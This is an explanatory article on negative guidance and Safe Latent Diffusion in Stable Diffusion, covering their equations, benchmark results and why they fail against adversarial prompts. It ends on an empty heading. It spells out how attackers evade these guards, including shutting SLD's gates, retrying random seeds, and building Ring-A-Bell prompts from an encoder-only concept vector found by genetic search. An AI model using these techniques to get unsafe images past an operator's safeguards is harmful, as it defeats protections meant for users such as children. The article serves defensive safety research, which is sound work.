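# Adversarial prompts that evade negative guidance in text-to-image models

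## How negative guidance is meant to keep unsafe content out of images

Text-to-image models produce a picture from a written description, the prompt. Stable Diffusion, the open model behind most of the research on this subject, was trained on more than two billion captioned images from the web, some of which showed nudity or violence. It can therefore produce such images too, sometimes for prompts that mention neither. Negative guidance is one way to prevent this. Whoever runs the model writes a short text naming the unwanted content, and at each step of generation the software pushes the unfinished picture away from what that text would produce. This does not change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. An adversarial prompt is one that somebody has searched for or optimised so that the guarded model produces the unwanted content anyway.

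*Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) describes several alternatives to negative guidance. Developers can remove unsafe images from the training data, but then they have to retrain the model, and heavy filtering can damage it in unexpected ways. They can also fine-tune the trained model to erase a concept. A hosted service can block certain words in prompts and scan images before showing them. Word filters miss prompts that look innocent, and scanning wastes the computation used to generate every image it rejects. Negative guidance is attractive mostly because it is flexible, since operators can change the policy by editing a sentence.

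### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design introduced by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. A text encoder first turns the prompt into an embedding, a table of numbers with one row for each token (a word or part of one). Stable Diffusion's encoder is CLIP, a separately trained model that accepts at most 77 tokens (*Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, 2025). The part of the system that makes the image receives only the embedding, not the words, so two prompts that look nothing alike can have much the same effect if their embeddings are close.

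The image network learns by removing noise. In training, the software compresses a picture into a smaller array of numbers, the latent, and adds random noise to it. The network receives the noisy latent, the step number and the embedding of the caption, and it has to predict the noise. Training minimises the squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

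where $\epsilon$ is the noise actually added, $z_t$ the noisy latent at step $t$, $\tau(y)$ the embedding of the text $y$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's noise prediction. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, subtracts a little of the predicted noise, and repeats, typically about 50 times. A decoder then turns the final latent into pixels.

The text enters the model through cross-attention layers. In each layer, one matrix of weights turns the text embedding into "keys" and another turns it into "values". The layer compares each region of the unfinished picture with the keys and adds a mixture of the values to that region, weighted by how well the keys match. A region that is becoming a dog draws heavily on the word "dog". Several methods of removing a concept rewrite these two matrices.

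Conditioning of this kind often follows the prompt too loosely, and the usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blanked out the condition for a random share of the examples, so that a single network learned to predict noise both with a condition and without one. During generation the software computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

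$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\varnothing + s_g\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

Here $\epsilon_\varnothing$ is the prediction with no text, $\epsilon_p$ is the prediction with the user's prompt, and $s_g$ is the guidance scale. At $s_g = 1$ the formula reduces to $\epsilon_p$. Larger values make the images match the prompt more closely and vary less. The documentation for Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion* lists 7.5 as the default.

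The difference $\epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing$ is a useful direction for a statistical reason. If both predictions were exact, subtracting more noise along it would move the picture towards images for which the prompt is a more probable description, as the gradient of an image classifier would, but without needing a classifier. Ho and Salimans note that real networks are not exact, and that the difference between two learned predictions need not be the gradient of any classifier. Using the difference still works well in practice, but "the direction of a concept" is only the network's estimate for one text at one stage of one picture.

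### Negative prompts

Turning the sign around gives negative guidance. In the version that Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, use as their baseline, the software computes a further prediction $\epsilon_S$ for a text $S$ that names the unwanted concept, and subtracts its direction with a fixed weight $w$:

$$\epsilon_p - w\,(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

Most software reaches a similar result by a shortcut. As Brack and colleagues describe it, the negative prompt takes the place of the empty text in classifier-free guidance, so that $\epsilon_S$ stands wherever $\epsilon_\varnothing$ stood. A little algebra shows what the substitution does:

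$$\epsilon_S + s_g(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S) \;=\; \epsilon_\varnothing + s_g(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing) - (s_g - 1)(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

The right-hand side is ordinary guidance minus the unwanted direction multiplied by $s_g - 1$, which is 6.5 at the default scale of 7.5. To push harder against nudity, an operator has to raise the scale for the user's prompt as well.

The weight is also the same at every step and for every picture, whether or not the image is heading towards nudity. According to Choi and colleagues, a fixed weight distorts harmless details in pictures where the unwanted concept never appears, and it can still be too weak against a determined attack. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) reports that applying a negative prompt too early can distort the structure of the original image, and proposes introducing it midway through generation.

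Most people use negative prompts to get better pictures, and the technique did not begin as a safety measure. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) quotes a list recommended for one image model, with entries such as "extra limbs" and "bad anatomy". If an operator fills the negative prompt with safety text, users can no longer use it to improve their pictures.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) designed Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) to be more selective, suppressing the unsafe parts of an image and leaving the rest nearly as it would have been. Their unsafe text was the same for every prompt they tested, a list of twenty terms including violence, nudity, blood, drug use and cruelty.

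At each step SLD computes all three noise predictions: without text ($\epsilon_\varnothing$), with the user's prompt ($\epsilon_p$) and with the unsafe text ($\epsilon_S$). It combines them as

$$\bar{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\varnothing + s_g\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing - \gamma)$$

Without the safety term $\gamma$ this is plain classifier-free guidance. Leaving momentum aside for a moment, the safety term is

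$$\gamma = \mu\,(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

so it points along the same unwanted direction as a negative prompt. The novelty is $\mu$, which is a separate number for each of the thousands of elements in the latent:

$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min\left(1,\; s_S\,|\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S|\right) & \text{where } \epsilon_p - \epsilon_S < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The lower line determines where SLD applies safety guidance. Where the prediction for the prompt exceeds the prediction for the unsafe text by at least the threshold $\lambda$, SLD treats that element as safe and doesn't adjust it. Everywhere else, it pushes the prediction away from the unsafe text, with a strength that grows with the gap between the two predictions, up to a maximum of 1. The paper prints "max" in this equation, but its text describes the behavior of a minimum, since it says that the scale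 is clipped and that a larger $s_S$ only sets more values to 1.

The Medium setting, for example, has a threshold of 0.01 and a safety scale $s_S$ of 1,000. If $\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S$ is −0.0004 for some element, the gate is open and $\mu$ is 0.4. If the difference is 0.005, the gate is also open, but the product of the scale and the difference is 5, so $\mu$ is capped at 1. If the difference is 0.02, the gate is shut and the element gets no push, so a prompt that keeps enough gates shut can evade the guidance. The Strong setting has a threshold of 0.025 and would also push on an element with a difference of 0.02.

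Two further devices control the timing. During a warm-up of $\delta$ steps SLD applies no safety term, so that the overall composition can form first. Meanwhile it keeps a running average $\nu$ of past safety terms, called momentum, and adds a share of it to the current one:

$$\gamma_t = \mu\,(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing) + s_m \nu_t, \qquad \nu_{t+1} = \beta_m \nu_t + (1-\beta_m)\gamma_t$$

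The average starts at zero and builds up even during the warm-up, so the push against content that formed in the early steps is stronger once negative guidance begins. If the same push recurred at every step, the total would approach $1/(1-s_m)$ times the original, which is about 1.4 times at Medium and double at Strong and Max.

Schramowski and colleagues recommend four groups of settings.

| Setting | Warm-up steps $\delta$ | Safety scale $s_S$ | Threshold $\lambda$ | Momentum share $s_m$ | Momentum decay $\beta_m$ |
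|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

For prompts that lead to nudity, they found that the Medium setting tended to produce something like a bikini, while Strong and Max produced progressively more clothing. Weak was enough to remove superficial blood splatters but could leave nudity in an oil painting unchanged.

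The Max setting is barely selective. Its threshold of 1.0 lets the safety guidance act on nearly every element, its scale of 5,000 brings most of them to the cap, and it has no warm-up. The result is close to a negative prompt with a weight of $s_g$ instead of $s_g - 1$, plus momentum. "Safe Latent Diffusion" notes the same resemblance in the images. It also says that Max probably gives up on keeping changes small, and suggests it for sensitive uses such as services for children, together with a filter on the finished images.

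With SLD at its Max setting, FID, a standard measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones, worsened from 14.43 without a guard to 18.76. In a user study, about 63% of judgements rated the guarded image as equal or better in quality. The SLD paper describes this as a slight preference for SLD, but the figure includes ties, so on its own it shows only that most judgements did not rate the guarded image as worse.

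### The original test

To test the guard, Schramowski and colleagues built a benchmark called Inappropriate Image Prompts, or I2P. They took the prompts from Lexica, a searchable collection of Stable Diffusion users' images and prompts. They searched for 26 keywords in seven categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity), kept up to 250 prompts per keyword, and had 4,703 after removing duplicates. Lexica's search compares the query with the image, so a prompt with harmless wording could be included because of its image. Only 1.5% of the prompts counted as toxic on an automatic scale for offensive language, which suggests that word filters would miss many of them.

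The team generated ten images for each prompt and checked them with two automatic classifiers. Q16 detects a broad range of inappropriate content, but almost none of its training images, which people in the United States had rated from immoral to praiseworthy, showed explicit nudity. NudeNet fills that gap by detecting exposed body parts. The team counted only exposed genitalia as sexually explicit, and called an image inappropriate if either classifier flagged it.

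| Guard on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | All I2P prompts | Sexual | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 35% | 43% |
| Negative prompt | 18% | 12% | 24% |
| SLD Weak | 29% | 23% | 36% |
| SLD Medium | 19% | 14% | 23% |
| SLD Strong | 13% | 9% | 17% |
| SLD Max | 9% | 6% | 14% |

SLD's main result is a fall from 39% to 9%, compared with 18% for a negative prompt with the same unsafe text. SLD beat the negative prompt only at its Strong and Max settings, and the formulas show that Max is nearly a negative prompt with momentum added. In later tests with adversarial prompts, the negative prompt did better than SLD even at those settings.

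Much of the remaining 9% may be false alarms, because Q16 flags many unobjectionable images, and Schramowski and colleagues put the classifiers' false-positive rate at roughly the level they measured for Max. But the average also hides differences between prompts. Among 25 I2P prompts chosen at random, the prompt with the worst set of images would have, on average, about 96% inappropriate images without a guard and still about 60% at Max. False alarms inflate the 60% too, but it suggests that the guard worked much less well on some prompts than on others.

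Brack and colleagues later ran I2P on 11 models and generated more than 1.5 million images. Negative prompts lowered the rate of inappropriate images on every model, but the size of the effect varied a great deal. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the rate fell from 38% to 16%, close to the earlier result. On Paella, which has a different architecture, it fell only from 55% to 40%. On MultiFusion, it fell from 31% to 6%. MultiFusion uses the same image network as Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the researchers credit its stronger text encoder for the larger drop. That makes sense, since a negative prompt can work only as well as the encoder represents its text. The researchers also warn that I2P may not generalise to other users and models, and that these classifiers were not designed for generated images.

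I2P has a more basic limitation as a test of evasion, which is that nobody had optimised its prompts to defeat the guard. The team collected them in September and October 2022, before it had published SLD, from people using Stable Diffusion for their own purposes. Some of those people certainly wanted nudity or gore, but none of them was choosing words to get round guidance away from twenty listed terms. I2P measures how often a guarded model produces unsafe images in something like ordinary use, and a guard that does well on it can still fail against someone who is trying to evade it.

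### Models with edited weights

The main alternative to negative guidance in this research is a weight-edited model, one whose developers have fine-tuned or rewritten its parameters to remove a concept, so that generation needs no extra step. ESD, an early method, trains negative guidance into the weights. It fine-tunes the network until its ordinary prediction for the unwanted concept $c$ matches $\epsilon_\varnothing - \eta(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$, which a frozen copy of the original model computes; *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the full loss. UCE needs no gradient training. It solves an equation for new key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers, redirecting the unwanted words while preserving chosen other concepts. RECE repeats such edits, each time finding an embedding that still produces the concept and erasing that too. MACE trains a small add-on for each concept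 and merges the add-ons into the model, for up to 100 concepts at once according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026). Researchers disagree about whether these methods remove a concept or only make it harder to reach. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), Lu, Kriplani and colleagues used UCE to erase objects and art styles. A classifier then found the erased concept in 4.4% of images for ordinary prompts, and in 71.2% when they optimised an embedding against the edited model.

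### What an attacker needs to know

The difficulty of finding an adversarial prompt depends on how much of the system the attacker can see. An attacker with only the text encoder can look for wording whose embedding resembles that of an unsafe prompt, without running the image model. This is realistic because the CLIP text encoder is public. A white-box attack uses the guarded model's noise predictions and their gradients, which show how a small change in the prompt's embedding would alter the result. A query-only attack uses only the images or refusals that the system returns, which are all that a customer of an online service can see.

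Researchers report the outcome as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of prompts or images for which a detector finds the unwanted content. A lower rate is safer. The I2P percentages are calculated the same way, but without an attack. An ASR depends on the detector and on what counts as a hit. Counting any bare skin gives a higher rate than counting only genitalia, even if the images are identical, and allowing several attempts per prompt gives a higher rate than allowing one. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, but differences between guards within one paper mean more.

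Negative guidance is part of the sampling software, so anyone who holds the model's weights can switch it off. In the public version of SLD, Hugging Face documents a setting that disables the safety term, and users can also rewrite the text that describes unsafe content. Someone running Stable Diffusion at home therefore doesn't need an adversarial prompt. Negative guidance matters where an operator controls the sampler and users control only the prompt, as on a website. White-box experiments are useful there as an estimate of the worst a well-informed user could do. Even there, the operator has to choose to use the safeguard. When Schramowski and colleagues tried the image generator on Lexica in 2022, it returned pictures that Stable Diffusion's own safety checker would have withheld.

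## What the mathematics says about steering away from one fixed description

Negative guidance compares noise predictions, one based on the user's prompt and another on unsafe text that the operator chose in advance. Because the unsafe text stays the same, an attacker can keep changing the prompt until subtracting the prediction for that text no longer removes the unwanted content.

The subtraction can fail in three ways. Its direction can be wrong, because many prompts lead to the same content but the software subtracts the direction of only one text. It can be too small, because a prompt with a strong enough effect can outweigh a subtraction whose size is fixed or capped. It may also not act on the parts of the picture, or at the steps, that decide whether the content appears. The formulas prove that each failure is possible, but experiments are needed to show whether any actual prompt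 causes one in Stable Diffusion.

### A worked example

This example illustrates SLD's formula with invented numbers and leaves out warm-up and momentum for now. For one element of the latent, the network predicts 0 without any text and 1.0 with the unsafe text.

At the Medium setting, SLD's gate opens where the prompt's prediction minus the unsafe text's prediction is below 0.01. Suppose the unsafe text gives 1.0 and the user's prompt gives 0.9. The difference is −0.1, so the gate opens. The safety scale of 1,000 brings the strength to its cap of 1, and SLD subtracts the full 1.0, leaving −0.1, which points slightly away from the unsafe content. If another prompt gives 1.2, the difference is 0.2, so the gate shuts and all 1.2 passes through uncorrected, even though this prompt has the larger unsafe signal.

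The Max setting has a threshold of 1.0, so SLD still applies its guidance to the second prompt. But the guidance strength can't exceed 1, so SLD only reduces 1.2 to 0.2.

In another element, the prediction is 0 both with the unsafe text and with no text, so there is nothing to subtract. If the user's prompt gives 1.2 there, all of it remains at every threshold and scale, even if this element matters for nudity in this particular picture.

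Classifier-free guidance multiplies whatever remains by the guidance scale. The table shows the results at the default scale of 7.5, with an ordinary negative prompt for comparison.

| Prompt's prediction | Unsafe text's prediction | No guard | Negative prompt | SLD Medium | SLD Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 6.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 2.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

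The gate works the other way round on elements where the unsafe text's prediction is negative. If the unsafe text gives −1.0, Medium corrects a prompt prediction of −1.2, because the difference is −0.2, but not one of −0.9. The sign of an element has nothing to do with nudity, so this looks like a side effect of comparing signed numbers. If a prompt's predictions all had the same signs as the unsafe text's but were a fifth larger in magnitude, Medium would correct the negative elements but not the large positive ones.

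Momentum can raise the push above the cap. At the Max setting, a push that recurs at every step builds up to about twice its original size, which would turn the remaining 0.2 into −0.8. But momentum only carries earlier pushes forward, so it adds nothing where the prediction for the unsafe text is 0 or where the gate has never opened.

### What exact negation would require

Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, worked out what a sampler would have to do to produce the model's usual range of pictures minus the unwanted ones. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a picture $x$, and $p(c \mid x)$ the probability that it shows the unwanted concept $c$. The target gives each picture a weight proportional to

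$$p(x)\,\bigl(1 - p(c \mid x)\bigr)$$

so a picture that certainly shows the concept gets a weight of zero, and a picture that certainly doesn't keeps the weight it had. A diffusion model moves the unfinished picture along the gradient of the logarithm of this quantity. The chain rule gives the correction that the sampler has to add:

$$-\,\frac{p(c \mid x)}{1 - p(c \mid x)}\;\nabla \log p(c \mid x)$$

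The gradient on the right is, apart from a scaling factor, the direction that negative guidance already uses. So if the network's predictions were exact, negative guidance would be wrong only in its weight, which is a constant when it should be the odds that the picture shows the concept.

The odds are about 0.01 when the probability is 1%, 1 when it is 50%, and 99 when it is 99%. A negative prompt at the default guidance scale has a weight of 6.5, which matches the odds only at a probability of about 87%. It pushes too hard below that probability and too weakly above it. *SafeCFG* (2024) also identifies pushing too hard as a cause of damage to clean images.

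The mismatch is worst for pictures that are already clearly unsafe. Once $p(c \mid x)$ is close to 1, it hardly changes as the picture changes, so its gradient is close to zero. The huge odds in the exact formula compensate for this, but a constant weight does not, so the push is weakest near the content it should prevent. Koulischer and colleagues plotted this for a toy case with three points on a plane, one of them forbidden. The constant-weight push was weak around the forbidden point and strong around the two permitted ones.

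A constant weight $\lambda$ also has a different target. Both Koulischer and colleagues and *ContrastiveCFG* (2024) note that it corresponds to

$$\frac{p(x)}{p(c \mid x)^{\lambda}}$$

which keeps growing as $p(c \mid x)$ approaches zero. Exact negation treats two pictures without nudity alike, even if one resembles the unsafe text less than the other. This expression favours whichever picture resembles it least. It may not even define a proper probability distribution, because the total can be infinite.

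It is much less certain how much of this applies to real image generators. Koulischer and colleagues tested the theory on one-dimensional mixtures of bell curves, where they could compute every quantity. The odds-weighted rule reproduced the desired distribution, while the constant weight failed completely. On small datasets of handwritten digits and everyday objects, their rule removed a class with less damage than negative prompts or SLD. But they warn against over-interpreting the toy cases, since negative prompts do work in practice. Their test on Stable Diffusion used only five prompts and did not measure whether the unwanted object had disappeared.

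Later work supports the derivation. *Signed Rectified Flow* (2026) starts from a different family of models and also derives a push whose strength varies with the ratio between the densities of unwanted and wanted pictures. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) proves that a sampler can reach an explicitly defined target in the limit by using sequential Monte Carlo, a technique that tracks many candidates at once and reweights them. The method uses existing negative guidance only to propose candidates, and it needs an estimate of $p(c \mid x)$ throughout generation.

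In theory the weight should depend on this probability, but so far nobody can estimate it reliably for open-ended prompts. With ten classes of small photographs, "not an aeroplane" means one of the other nine. Choi and colleagues point out that "not nudity" is no such class when users can ask for anything, so the probability has no clear reference point. When they ran the odds-weighted rule on Stable Diffusion, the estimated probability stayed moderate and the weight stayed close to zero. When they multiplied the weight by ten, the attack success rate on P4D, a recorded set of adversarial prompts, rose from 52% to 64%. Changing how quickly the estimate reacts could make the rule effective, but it worsened harmless images.

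### Direction

Even exact negation would remove only what the network associates with a particular description. In $p(c \mid x)$, $c$ is a text such as "nudity". If the network assigns that text a low probability for a picture of a naked person, the formula does not suppress the picture.

The usual subtraction has a further problem when the user supplies a prompt. Choi and colleagues show that the exact correction then depends on the difference between two predictions, one for the prompt and the concept together and one for the prompt alone. This difference is what nudity would add to this user's picture. Negative guidance instead uses $\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing$, which is what the unsafe text would add without a prompt.

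The two are the same if the effects of different texts add up, a common assumption in methods that combine concepts. This holds when, for a given unfinished picture, the user's prompt gives no further information about whether the concept is present. That may be roughly true for an ordinary prompt, but an adversarial prompt violates it almost by definition, because someone chose it to make the unwanted content likely. This follows from the algebra, but how large the error is for real attacks remains an open question.

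Suppose the vector for the user's prompt has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the vector for the unsafe text, which is a substantial overlap. Removing the whole overlap still leaves 80% of the prompt vector's length, since $\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2} = 0.8$. The remainder might represent only a sofa and a window, but it might also contain part of what makes the picture unsafe, which no amount of subtraction along the unsafe direction would remove.

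Some refinements of negative prompts would make this worse if an operator used them for safety. *ContrastiveCFG* describes earlier work that removes the part of the negative term parallel to the prompt's direction, so that the two don't conflict. This is sensible for producing a better picture, but it would fail as a safeguard because, when a prompt points straight at the unsafe content, it would remove the entire push away from that content.

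Some evidence suggests that unsafe content doesn't lie along one direction. Schramowski and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.22, between how toxic a prompt's wording was and how often its images were inappropriate, so different texts must lead to similar pictures. Choi and colleagues scored candidate words by how strongly each matched the images from two sets of adversarial prompts. For MMA-Diffusion, the best matches were terms for sexual intercourse and pornography. For P4D, they were mostly terms for nudity and erotic art, though the list was somewhat different for P4D prompts about men. A text that suits one attack may therefore match another poorly.

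*No Safe Dose* (2026) reports a more direct test. The researchers calculated the difference between the average embeddings of 400 prompts from unsafe categories and 400 safe prompts, and removed this "unsafe direction" from the text embedding during generation. Over 256 prompts with 16 images each, 15.6% of images were unsafe before the removal and 16.8% after. Removing a random direction of the same size gave 15.4%. All three margins of error overlap, so the test provides no evidence that removing the "unsafe direction" made the images safer.

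This is only suggestive for negative guidance, because the experiment changed the embedding, while negative guidance subtracts noise predictions, which the network recomputes for each partly denoised image. The average also combined nudity with violence, self-harm and weapons, and the resulting direction might not match any of them. SLD's list of twenty terms may have the same problem, but the experiment didn't test that.

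In the extreme case, the direction nearly vanishes. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) studies models that developers have already fine-tuned to ignore words such as those for sexual acts. These models make nearly the same prediction with the unsafe text as with no text, so every element of the latent behaves like the second element in the worked example. The paper proposes replacing the unsafe text with a learned embedding, one of several repairs that researchers have tried.

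### Size

Where the direction is right, the push can still be too small. If SLD's strength is at its cap of 1 everywhere, and momentum plays no part, its formula reduces to

$$\bar{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\varnothing + s_g\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S)$$

Any part of the prompt's prediction that goes beyond the unsafe text's prediction remains, and the guidance scale multiplies it. Raising the safety scale can't change this, because the safety scale only determines how soon an element reaches the cap. Schramowski and colleagues chose the cap because predictions outside the range seen in training tend to produce artifacts.

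Yu and Moon (2025) argue in *SP-Guard* that the cap is one reason SLD leaves some images unsafe even at Max. In one of their examples, Max changed the picture a great deal, but the result was just as unsafe. They attribute this to the gate, which at high settings opens over large areas unrelated to the unsafe content, so the push also rearranges the background. The cap follows from the formula, but their explanation of this picture, though plausible, rests on looking at a few examples and the areas where SLD applied its push.

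They also object to how SLD sets its strength below the cap. The strength grows with the gap between the prompt's prediction and the unsafe text's prediction, falling to zero as they become equal, though one would expect it to shrink as the gap grows. The objection is correct but matters less than it seems. An element reaches the cap once the gap is 0.005 at Weak, 0.001 at Medium and 0.0002 at Max, so at the strong settings nearly every element with an open gate gets the full strength.

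Studies disagree on whether negative prompts resist adversarial prompts better than SLD Max does. They might be expected to, because they have no gate that the user's wording can shut. On one version of Ring-A-Bell, another recorded set of adversarial prompts, Choi and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 21% for a negative prompt and 79% for SLD Max. Yu and Moon also used Ring-A-Bell and found 73% for a negative prompt and 34% for SLD Max. The two teams used different detectors. Choi and colleagues' negative prompt also listed only terms for nudity, while Yu and Moon were testing guards against several kinds of unsafe content at once. Neither team tested whether the negative prompt's wording explains the reversal, but if it explains much of it, the choice of unsafe text matters at least as much as the rule for applying it.

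### Gate and timing

SLD's warm-up leaves the first steps entirely to the user's prompt, except at the Max setting. Yu and Moon cite earlier findings that text has most of its influence early in generation, while later steps mainly fill in detail. A warm-up therefore omits safety guidance during some of the steps when the prompt has the most effect.

Starting earlier is not always better. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* used the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 2 to trace when the words of a prompt connect with the right part of the picture over 30 steps. When the ordinary prompt asked for a woman with glasses, the word "glasses" became linked to the face within the first four steps. When "glasses" was in the negative prompt, this took until the eighth step. The delay occurs because the network makes the two predictions separately and they influence each other only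 through the picture that results from subtracting them, so the negative prompt has nothing to act on until the ordinary prompt has produced something.

The researchers then measured this delay on ten pairs of prompts with ten random starts each. Attention to nouns in the negative prompt, relative to the related word in the ordinary prompt, peaked at about the fifth step, while for adjectives it levelled off around the tenth. The researchers suggest that a negative prompt deletes an object by cancelling the noise prediction that would have drawn it, which works only if the cancellation starts in time. In one successful case, the negative prompt's attention settled on a potted plant between steps 4 and 7, and the plant disappeared. In a failed case, the attention didn't reach the right corner until step 8, when the object was nearly complete, and only fine details changed.

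Applying the negative prompt too early can even create the object it is meant to remove. When the researchers used "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps, glasses appeared in a picture that otherwise had none. They suggest that subtracting an object's outline from a plain background also leaves an outline, which the model then completes. They present the cancellation account as a hypothesis, and it is based on ordinary objects and prompts not designed to evade negative guidance.

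No fixed schedule can avoid both problems, because the right moment differs from picture to picture. Koulischer and colleagues saw their odds-weighted push become active at different steps depending on the prompt and the course of generation. In theory, an attacker could look for prompts that establish the unwanted content during the warm-up, but none of these studies looked for such prompts.

Timing is harder to set in newer models that need only a few steps. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) examined Safety-Guided Flow, which applies its correction only during the first 20% of generation. With four sampling steps, none fell within that window, so the safeguard did nothing until the researchers widened it. SLD's Medium setting would also provide no safety guidance in a four-step generation, because its warm-up lasts ten steps.

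Whether a prompt produces an unsafe image also depends on the random starting noise. In *No Safe Dose*, 40% of the prompts produced unsafe images from some starting noises but not others, and only 2% produced them every time. A guard that blocks the content from one starting noise may miss it from another, so an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of producing an unsafe image despite the guard, 20 attempts would produce at least one about 64% of the time.

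### One text for four jobs

*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) offers a shared explanation for these failures. In many safeguards of this type, a single unsafe condition specifies what to avoid, indicates whether the current picture contains it, supplies the correction, and determines when the correction is active. The paper calls this a coupled control chain and argues that it works when the unsafe content is explicit and matches the chosen condition, but becomes unreliable when harmful and harmless content are entangled. In a picture of a swimmer, for example, bare skin fits both an innocent request and the unsafe description. The safeguard may then correct too weakly and leave nudity in place, or correct too broadly and spoil the picture.

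SLD's equations couple detection and correction because both depend on the prediction $\epsilon_S$. This prediction gives the direction of the push, and its difference from $\epsilon_p$ determines whether each gate opens and how strong the push is. SLD repeats this comparison at every step, so outside the warm-up the comparison also controls the timing. If the unsafe text describes a prompt badly, SLD can therefore fail to detect the prompt and also push in the wrong direction. These errors are likely to occur together, and a second check with the same text would probably share them. A plain negative prompt is less coupled because it applies the push without a detection step.

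It is harder to establish whether coupling is the main reason attacks succeed. The paper's closest test used SAFREE, a safeguard that filters the text embedding. Replacing any one stage of the new control method with SAFREE's default behavior let more attacks through, which is good evidence that the stages are useful together. But the test doesn't isolate coupling as the cause of the original failures, and the researchers did not repeat it on SLD.

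### Would a stronger push be enough?

Increasing the guidance strength would solve only part of the problem. In the worked example, raising it from 1 to 1.2 would cancel the first element completely. It would not change the element where the prediction for the unsafe text is 0, because any multiple of zero is zero, and it would have no effect at steps when the guidance is inactive.

A stronger push also makes images from harmless prompts worse. On ordinary photo captions, Yu and Moon found that FID worsened from 19.36 without a guard to 33.85 with SLD at Max, and the images matched their captions less well. *What does guidance do?* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect problems at high strengths, because even in a simple setting, a small error in the network's predictions for rare inputs can send strongly guided samples far off course.

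Despite that tradeoff, SLD at Max did not protect reliably. Yu and Moon's detectors still flagged 34% of images from Ring-A-Bell prompts and 42% from MMA-Diffusion prompts.

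## Prompts prepared in advance with a text encoder alone

*Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) describes the attack behind one of the prompt sets that Yu and Moon used. The attacker prepares the prompts with only a text encoder, without using the guarded model or needing to know which guard the operator chose. Later researchers, including Choi and colleagues, have reused the prompts as a fixed benchmark, and the original team also tried adapted versions on public image services.

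### The concept vector

The method starts with pairs of prompts that match except for the concept. In one published pair for violence, the words that differ are "bleeding" and "fine". The software subtracts the embedding of the prompt without the concept from the embedding of the prompt with it, and averages the differences over all $N$ pairs:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(P_i^{c}) - f(P_i^{\neg c})\right]$$

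Here $f$ is the text encoder, $P_i^{c}$ and $P_i^{\neg c}$ are the two prompts in pair $i$, and $\hat{c}$ is the concept vector.

Averaging removes most of what is particular to each pair. Suppose the concept is snow, a harmless example, and each embedding has only two numbers. One pair describes a street with and without snow, and the difference between its embeddings is (1.2, 0.4). Another describes a mountain with and without snow, with a difference of (0.8, −0.4). The average is (1, 0), so the second number, which came from the scenery, cancels out. Real CLIP embeddings have 77 rows of 768 numbers, and the cancellation is only approximate.

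The next step adds the vector to the embedding of a starting prompt $P$, with a strength $\eta$:

$$\tilde{P} = f(P) + \eta\,\hat{c}$$

The result is a list of numbers, but a user of a website can only type text. The last step therefore looks for a prompt $\hat{P}$ of $K$ tokens whose embedding lies as close as possible to the target:

$$\min_{\hat{P}\,\in\,S^K}\;\lVert f(\hat{P}) - \tilde{P}\rVert^2$$

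$S$ is the encoder's vocabulary. CLIP's has 49,408 entries, so there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts, far too many to check. Hsu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which recombines and randomly alters a population of candidate prompts and keeps those that come closest. This doesn't guarantee an exact match, and the resulting prompts are mostly fragments of words. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erased but Exploitable* that even a simple gibberish detector could catch such prompts.

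None of the three formulas contains a noise prediction, a guidance setting or the operator's unsafe text. The attack doesn't need them because negative guidance changes only the sampling. Stable Diffusion turns a given prompt into the same embedding with or without negative guidance. A model like ESD also produces that embedding, because its developers fine-tuned the image network but not the text encoder. Komaei Koma and colleagues note that the attacker does have to know which encoder the target uses. This is public for Stable Diffusion, but the requirement makes the usual label "black-box" slightly inaccurate.

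### Results on guarded versions of Stable Diffusion

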